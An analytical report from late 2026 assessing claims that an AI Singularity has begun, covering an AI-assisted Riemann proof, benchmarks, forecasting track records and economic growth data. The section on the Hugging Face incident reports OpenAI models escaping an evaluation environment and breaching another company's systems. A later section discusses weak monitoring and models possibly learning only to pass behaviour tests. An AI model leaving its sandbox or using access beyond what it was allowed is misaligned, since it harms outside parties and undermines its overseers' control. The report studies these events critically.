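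It is unclear whether Claude could have done it with a less expert partner, or alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed its human guide. Anthropic's report in August that a request to Claude about the hypothesis had led only to a partial result supports that view, but Claude may have improved since then. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), on a number theorist's blog, asks how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, and guesses "surely some of both".

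Alessandro Masullo had also worked on a proof, without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI found problems in the draft within hours. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between AI and human ability, though one unfinished draft is a small sample of the latter.

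### A proof that nobody could follow

Musk had told Diamandis to expect AI to produce work in every field that no human understands, and the Riemann proof came close to this in number theory. An expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

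This is partly a matter of presentation. A well-organised proof of the same length would be much easier to follow, and Sernau's group has already written a longer edition of its version for human readers. Mathematicians are trying hard to understand the proof. Hundreds came to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it at Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. If they understand it by the summer, it will have been beyond specialists' understanding for a few months, which is also true of many proofs by people.

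De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight and be shareable, so AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls short. This reasonably explains why mathematicians want proofs, but it is a strange way to define them. The hypothesis was uncertain on 19 November and certain a few days later, and a word for what changed would be useful. Their argument works better as a claim about which intellectual work AI hasn't taken over. Mathematicians also explain and simplify results and decide which questions are worth asking, and there is no good evidence that AI does these things better than the best people.

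Another doubt is whether the proof was original. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell, and compares it to the brute force with which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to have made such a connection, because it draws on much of the number theory of the past 50 years.

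In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. AI probably has overtaken people at proving theorems, but OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of this than the Riemann proof, because Alpöge was involved in that proof throughout.

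### Theoretical physics

AI has done similarly well in theoretical physics, where proofs are less formal. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 research calculations whose answers nobody had published, so the models couldn't have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The graders first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

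With only 50 problems, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%. More importantly, somebody else had chosen the problems and stated them clearly. Physicists spend much of their time finding a calculation worth doing, and the test left that out. Still, doing such calculations is a large part of a theorist's training, and hardly any physicist could do 49 of them across different specialities in 50 days.

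### What models still did badly

Four days after the Riemann announcement, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

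Occasional errors can produce a drop like that. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time is right five times out of five only 86% of the time. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would have to test them with the same repetitions. The type of error is more revealing, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where letting the models reason for longer helped far less than it did with text. This seems to be a real gap between models and people rather than a result of careless mistakes. One real weakness is enough for the argument here, even though the sample exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, since the researchers started from known failures.

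Models also don't keep learning from their work, a weakness Bostrom pointed out. Written records can replace some of a worker's memory. Alpöge and Claude kept the Riemann project going for weeks, and Claude later reconstructed the timeline by searching through what they had done. But a person who spent six weeks on that proof would become a better number theorist, while a new conversation with Claude begins without any of that experience unless someone supplies the notes.

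Robots are much further behind, as Brooks's verdict on humanoids suggests. That doesn't count directly against a claim about *intellectual* work, but physical and intellectual work overlap in jobs such as running a laboratory or repairing a machine, where much of the thinking depends on handling things. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, thinks AI now mainly lacks on-the-ground know-how, not intelligence. A surgeon or a good foreman might reply that most of the intelligence in their work is know-how.

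### Marcus's ten tasks, rescored

At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, Marcus used the same list to argue that the Singularity had not arrived. He counted "no more than two" tasks that AI could do, but didn't name them. The table shows the tasks rescored on the evidence up to early December.

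| Task | Could AI do it? | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists, jokes and the characters' motives | Not shown | Yes: models handle the dialogue well, but vision is a weak point |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably | Yes, over "reliably" |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up | Possibly | Yes, over how rare errors must be |
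| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Not shown | Yes |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Possibly | Yes: software can check that a case exists, but persuasiveness is a matter of opinion |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Possibly | Yes, over "bug-free" |
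| 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | No | A little, since quality is a matter of taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | No | A little, for the same reason |
| 9. Make Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably, in mathematics | Yes |
| 10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Very nearly | A little, over "any" |

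The evidence is strongest for the tenth task. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes doing the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long. A judge could still object that staff directed the agents, or that the agents might fail on some obscure proof, though such a proof would be an unusual choice for the test.

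Whether AI has passed Marcus's ninth test depends on whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize. The Riemann proof had too much human help to qualify. OpenAI's October results, most of them from a single prompt, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better candidates. The Riemann archive is 17 million lines of code that compile without an error, but an expert asked for it, and Marcus's sixth test allows for a customer who can't say precisely what the program should do.

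A strict judge could therefore still credit AI with one task or none, and a generous one could credit it with six. Marcus's count of at most two remains defensible, but it is nearer the bottom of the range than it was in the summer. Brundage needs eight, so he would have to win nearly every disputed case or see progress on films, games or literature. This reading of the Singularity would require all ten and much more. The list is a harsh test of *human-level* ability, because very few people could do even half of it, but Musk announced superintelligence.

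### Will success at checkable problems spread?

A few weaknesses might not matter for long if the methods that solved the Riemann hypothesis also work elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, made this argument on the day of the announcement, in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes building better AI, since one can test whether an AI has improved.

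The first step is plausible because of how companies train models. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Lean can mark proofs perfectly and with little computation. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that ability in AI research has much in common with ability in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, three fields in which AI has advanced quickly.

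Yudkowsky also argues that the Riemann hypothesis is a better test than the famous problems AI solved earlier in the year, because those may have happened to be easy for AI, while people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Häggström gives an example from 2024, when Andrew Sutherland said that an AI that could prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". Two years later, Sutherland was checking the proof with Claude's help. However, the AI worked with Alpöge, which weakens the test, since the people who named the sign presumably imagined an AI working alone.

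Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Although a weapon needs 90%, enriching natural uranium to 15% takes most of the work of getting to 90%. His critics doubt that AI is similarly far along.

The main reply, from Williams, is that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models might solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody can quickly mark a wedding plan right or wrong, because the results only show on the day and the couple may disagree about them. Much of the work in law, management, teaching and politics is similarly hard to mark. Companies can instead train models on people's ratings of their answers, but the models then learn partly to please the raters.

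AI research falls between the two. A program can measure exactly how well a new model predicts text, but full-sized experiments are slow and expensive, so a model gets far fewer attempts than it does with Lean. No program can grade the choice of which experiments are worth running, and the models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks fit this. So Yudkowsky's second step seems about half right. Training on checkable problems should help a lot with finding more efficient algorithms, where small experiments give clear answers, but less with choosing a research direction.

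Half might be enough for Musk, since Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion needs only one self-amplifying ability. The improved AI might then find a way to learn the kinds of work that nobody can grade. That would support the self-improvement reading of Musk's claim before the reading about surpassing people. The same METR tasks can test whether models' skills spread in this way, because models whose skills do spread should start to improve on those tasks as quickly as on code, without training aimed at them.

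## Did events in 2026 escape prediction or control?

Most forecasters got AI badly wrong in 2026, usually by underestimating it. Vinge's reading of the Singularity also requires that people keep missing even after they have learned from their last mistakes. Something like this happened in mathematics, but the errors in other areas look more ordinary. As for control, some of OpenAI's models left a test environment in July and reached another company's systems, but people shut them down.

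### The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In July 2026, its forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s. A week before Alpöge announced the proof in November, the forecast was 2035. Mowshowitz calls the comparison slightly unfair because many users enter a date and don't revise it. He thinks the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

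The forecast date had moved at least five years closer in about four months, so some users had noticed what AI was doing in mathematics, but they were still far off. AI did no better. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake, which it later acknowledged, was overlooking that someone who asks such an odd question may have heard something.

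Within a week, traders then raised the market price for someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The traders had new evidence, since the proof of VP ≠ VNP came out that week. Still, a tenfold change in a few days suggests that they had little idea how likely a resolution was.

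A single theorem is a poor test of whether the world has become unpredictable. Andrew Wiles surprised nearly everyone in 1993 with his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had worked on in secret for years, and that was not a singularity. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, so in July there was no argument to hear about. AI researchers had also made a wrong forecast about a whole class of problems, which is harder to explain away.

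### How each group of forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months, so anyone who assumed somewhat later dates than theirs would have forecast well.

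| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
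| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The most embarrassing miss is in the last row, where the researchers, who had all published at top conferences, expected in December 2024 to wait about thirty years for something that took less than two. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to get it right, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called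 "pure fantasy".

Todd has some stake in this conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many people accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he also lists his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now, and he counts that forecast as correct.

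He traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often chose a number halfway between the two forecasts. He also misread the early part of the curve. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4%. Adding two points again gives a forecast of 6%, while doubling again gives 8% and then 16%. Doubling is the better guide at low scores, though it has to stop before 100%.

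By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that. This counts against Vinge's reading, because forecasters can adjust for an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, which they can't do when the errors have no pattern.

Forecasters can easily overcorrect, though. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the best agents would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. Clark, in *Import AI 448*, quotes her as concluding that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative" and guessing more than 100 hours instead. By late November the horizon was about a working week, and at the current rate of growth it would be around 50 hours at New Year, twice her first forecast and half her second. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is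 rough, but extending METR's trend in January would have come closer than either forecast.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts often enough for readers to track how they change. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. Many of its forecasts concern an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

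In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for that milestone three to five years later, from 2027 or 2028 under its old model to about 2032 under its new one. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the change came mainly from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less from developments in AI. The forecast dates then began to move earlier again.

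| Forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone | During 2027 | During 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's revised trend, which was faster and which new models had kept up with. Kokotajlo's date also changed because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

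The forecasts are very sensitive to such judgments, as one can see from the simple method in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It starts with uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up work, in this case coding. With an uplift of 2, programmers work twice as fast, so the *extra* speed is 1. The method assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. If U is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

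d × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo put U at 2 and d at 5 months. These values give 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The next table changes one input at a time, using other figures the group considered.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
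| 1.04, the low figure from METR's second trial | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The forecast shifts by more than two and a half years depending on which estimate one accepts of how much AI helps programmers today. Better information about the present would greatly improve these forecasts, and AI companies hold much of it.

In August the group was reassured that three different methods gave similar dates. It said its timelines had shortened only slightly and that it felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration changed all the authors' minds. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. Such an AI would make all human AI researchers unnecessary, and in the group's model it comes after the automated coder. Lifland's date for the automated coder must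 therefore have become at least two years earlier in the space of three months.

The new methods also give fairly similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but after August that agreement is not very reassuring. Several of them use much the same evidence, so if METR's estimate is too high, those methods will all be wrong.

### What stayed on trend

Other measures were less surprising. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against the events of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in, and by August they thought it was 70% to 90%. At 65%, a year of the scenario's events takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

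The average combines quite different results. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October, rather than in June as forecast. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The time horizon grew at almost exactly the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only two-thirds of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

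Individual models could also be on trend, even when they did something for the first time. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR still considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement".

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged AI's help with research to be behind the scenario, but by the November update's calculation, the speed-up in AI progress due to AI itself was five months ahead of it. AI's contribution may have changed very quickly in nine months, or nobody may yet be able to measure it well enough to say whether it was ever ahead or behind.

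### Wrong dates or no prediction at all?

People had predicted most of the big AI events of 2026, even if they got some of the timing wrong. They had expected AI to take over coding and then speed up AI research, and they had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before anyone found one. A scenario that was too fast by 10% to 30% after more than a year is a fairly good forecast for a new technology, whatever one thinks of its ending.

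Vinge wrote that "our models must be discarded", but the AI Futures Project kept its existing model in November. It ran many simulated futures and threw out those that didn't match METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The new date was also within the range the group had thought possible. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving before October 2070. A date could easily fall within a range of 43 years, and such a range would give little help to someone planning for the 2030s.

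Ordinary events also seem to be about as predictable as before. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Because this compares AI with people, it would still hold if events had become harder for both to predict. It is also unclear how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. People deciding what to do about AI mostly need answers to conditional questions.

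The forecasters' current expectations are a better argument for Vinge's reading. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even if those estimates are well calibrated, someone who thinks this is about as likely as not can't say much about 2029. If they are right, the period over which anyone can usefully forecast the world has shrunk to a year or two, though it may be no shorter than it was in 2024 if they have overreacted to METR's report. The next few updates should help show which is the case.

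### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent had run on its models, which had left a test environment during an evaluation. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

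Musk and Altman both declared within days that we were in the Singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the incident as a reason to think Altman might have a point, but Altman's quoted remarks don't mention it, and his gentle version of the Singularity doesn't require a loss of control.

Jackson, the research director who said a Singularity would require AI to set its own goals, agreed that it would also involve AI escaping a test environment and human control. He accepted that the models had crossed a boundary. But they were trying to complete a task people had given them, in a way the researchers hadn't foreseen, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

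Jackson's reading fits the facts better. OpenAI's failure to keep its models inside the limits it set was serious, and another company had to deal with the consequences. But people could still stop the models. Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew whose agent it was, so its defence didn't depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

The incident is weak evidence about what would happen with a more capable model that tried to stay on. Nothing in Jackson's account suggests that these models were trying to, and a system that doesn't resist is easier to shut down.

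### Why METR thought the risk was low

A few weeks after the incident, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The rating for high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the full report.

METR reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.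 Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access that METR later had. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. The review seems credible within that limited scope, since a company with something to hide would presumably have preferred a kinder one.

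A model that is safe because of good training might stay safe as it becomes more capable. But if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, each improvement reduces the safety margin, and METR estimated that Anthropic was now making improvements about twice as fast. So the judgment that counts against a loss of control in 2026 gives little assurance about 2027.

It is also getting harder to know how much margin is left. In June, METR's 38 tasks included too few hard ones to find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities. METR believed the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success to pursue. By November, Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their update that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".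 Arguing that AI is safe because it can't do certain things requires tests that the AI fails, and evaluators were running short of them.

Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

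Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. This is modest evidence against LaPresse's "point of no return", since the companies building the most capable AI could still choose to slow down. Lifland and colleagues evidently also think a slowdown is possible, because they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Getting competing companies and governments to keep such an agreement would be a much harder test of control than shutting down a single agent.

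## Did the economy change as the claim implies?

In the latest official figures, the US economy was growing at an annual rate of 4.3%, less than half the slowest rate that would meet Musk's forecast. Companies were spending huge sums on building AI, but there was much less evidence that using it had made the rest of the economy more productive. People who think the Singularity has begun can reply that an economy takes years to absorb a new technology. That is a fair point in 2026, but it gets weaker the longer the expected growth fails to appear.

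### What Musk promised

On 24 December 2025, eleven days before he replied to Holz, Musk posted, "Double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months." According to ForkLog, he meant US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and thought triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. Asianet Newsable notes that figures released the day before had put US growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, the fastest in two years, which may have encouraged him.

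His deadline falls between 24 December 2026 and 24 June 2027, so the forecast is still open. He didn't say whether he meant growth adjusted for inflation, which is what economists nearly always mean. Without that adjustment, growth was probably already 7% or 8%, but the part that comes from rising prices doesn't make people richer.

Most of his other promises are for much later. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his November 2025 prediction that work would become optional between about 2035 and 2045, and that people would have jobs for the same reason that some grow their own vegetables. On *Moonshots* he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that he expected a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income",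 and better medical care within five years than anyone can get today.

The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Musk expected AI to add 20% to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion, to the world economy, and perhaps ten times more with humanoid robots. Those amounts only make sense as an increase in the size of the economy, not in its yearly growth rate. Spread over ten years, the increase from AI alone would add about two or three percentage points to growth each year. With the robots, the economy would become three or four times as large, which would take growth of 12% to 15% a year over ten years. By these figures, growth would reach double digits only with the robots, unless the whole gain from AI arrived within about two years.

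### What would an economic Singularity look like?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) describes a boundary that information technology might cross, after which economic growth would keep speeding up. He puts the Singularity at the point when growth passes 20% a year. The table compares that rate with ordinary growth.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years |
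|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times as large |
| 4.3%, the latest US rate | 16 years | 1.5 times |
| 10%, the least that would meet Musk's forecast | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20%, Nordhaus's threshold | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |
| 100%, the least that counts as "triple-digit" | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Double-digit growth has happened before. China's economy grew about 10% a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and the US economy last grew that fast over a full year during mobilisation for the Second World War. It also grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in one quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after lockdowns. A single quarter above 10% would therefore be weak evidence that Musk was right.

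Nordhaus's argument depends on how easily computers can replace the other inputs to production, which he mostly treats as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using over 1% more computing per worker, the elasticity is above 1, and computing's share of their costs grows. If they increase it by less than 1%, that share shrinks. Even almost free computing could then add little to growth, because the economy can grow only as fast as the work that computers can't do.

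With an elasticity above 1, computing eventually does nearly all the work, including the work of making more computers. The growth rate of output then approaches

h + s × (Y/K)

where h is the rate at which computing improves, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K itself grows at the rate h, so growth never settles down. If h is 10%, s is 20% and Y/K starts at 0.5, output grows by 20% a year at first, by about 30% after seven years and by about 50% after fourteen. Output still never reaches infinity on a fixed date, unlike growth in proportion to the square of the level.

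Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in this model speeds up even though the pace of innovation stays the same. The model therefore doesn't need Good's intelligence explosion. Such an explosion also wouldn't raise total output much if other work remained hard to replace. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, accepts the economist Robin Hanson's argument that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but leaves such AI out of its analysis.

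Nordhaus's model also bears on Musk's advice about retirement. In the simulation, nearly all income ends up going to the owners of capital, but wages still rise faster and faster because total income grows so much. Retired people don't earn wages, so they would depend on what they owned or what governments gave them. An economic Singularity could therefore make savings matter more, unless someone sets up the universal income that Musk expects. Rogelberg notes that Musk has not explained how it would work.

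### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what the US statistics should show if such a Singularity were approaching, and checked them with data up to about 2015.

| Test | Why it should hold before a Singularity | His result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise the work that machines can't do limits growth | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| 2. Productivity growth is rising | Accelerating output is the main prediction | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
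| 3. Capital's share of income is rising | Machines do more of the work, so their owners get more of the income | Yes, but about a century away |
| 4. Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Improving machines accumulate faster than output grows | No |
| 5. Computers and software are a rising share of all capital | They eventually replace everything else | Yes, but more than a century away |
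| 6. Productivity is surging in industries that use information technology | Gains that statisticians miss in computing should still show up among its users | No |

For the third and fifth tests, he extended past trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. Capital's share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100.

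He also looked at 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Spending had shifted slightly away from the products that were improving fastest, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was "not near", which was a reasonable reading of his data. But all of that data is from before ChatGPT, and extending slow trends is a bad way to detect a sudden change. His tests are more useful than the dates he projected, since anyone can repeat them with new figures.

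### The tests in 2026

The most recent data are on productivity, the output from each hour of work. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first official estimate for July to September, an annual rate of 3.6%. On 8 December the government raised it to 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and over the whole year productivity rose by 2.4%. That is a little above the US average of roughly 2% since the Second World War and below the rate of nearly 3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Productivity growth may be starting to accelerate, but so far it is well within the normal range.

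Part of the improvement also comes from a revised estimate of how much prices had risen. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government revised GDP growth up from 3.4% to 4.3%, after 2.2% in the previous quarter. According to *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026), software accounted for much of the increase in investment, mainly because statisticians had new data on software prices. When they lower their estimate of a price rise, the same spending counts as more software. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but the revision doesn't mean that workers became more productive.

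Labour costs give a rough check on the third test. Labour's share of income is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. Labour costs per unit rose by 1.8% over the year, while consumer prices rose by 3.6%, or by 3.1% without food and energy. If the prices businesses charged rose about as fast as consumer prices, capital's share of income grew by around 0.75 to 1 percentage point, roughly twice the trend Nordhaus found. Even at a full point a year, capital's share would take 40 years to go from 40% to 80%, and one year is too short to establish a trend.

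The fifth test looks strongly positive, but rising computer prices make it easier to pass for a reason unrelated to a Singularity. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that investment in information equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 12.7% for business investment as a whole. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that computer prices, which had been falling, rose at a rate of 13.1%. Nordhaus measured each kind of capital at its current cost, so more expensive chips raise computing's share even if nobody gets more of them. His Singularity also depends on computing rapidly becoming cheaper. The effect on the test may not last, because the price rise may reflect only a temporary shortage.

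There is less evidence on the sixth test. In the first estimates, manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of 0.3%, compared with 3.6% for business in general. Whatever was raising productivity was apparently not affecting most factories.

### How much growth came from AI?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is a large share of total growth, but GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When a company buys a foreign chip for its data centre, statisticians add the chip to investment and subtract it as an import. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers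 and chips in the third quarter were about equal to investment in computers and software, so the two nearly cancelled out.

Chinn's figures leave out data centre construction, which mostly employs people in the United States. Baker thinks AI also raised consumer spending, because rising AI share prices made shareholders richer, but took construction workers and other resources away from other projects. AI investment probably added to growth, and 1.3 points seems more likely to be too high than too low.

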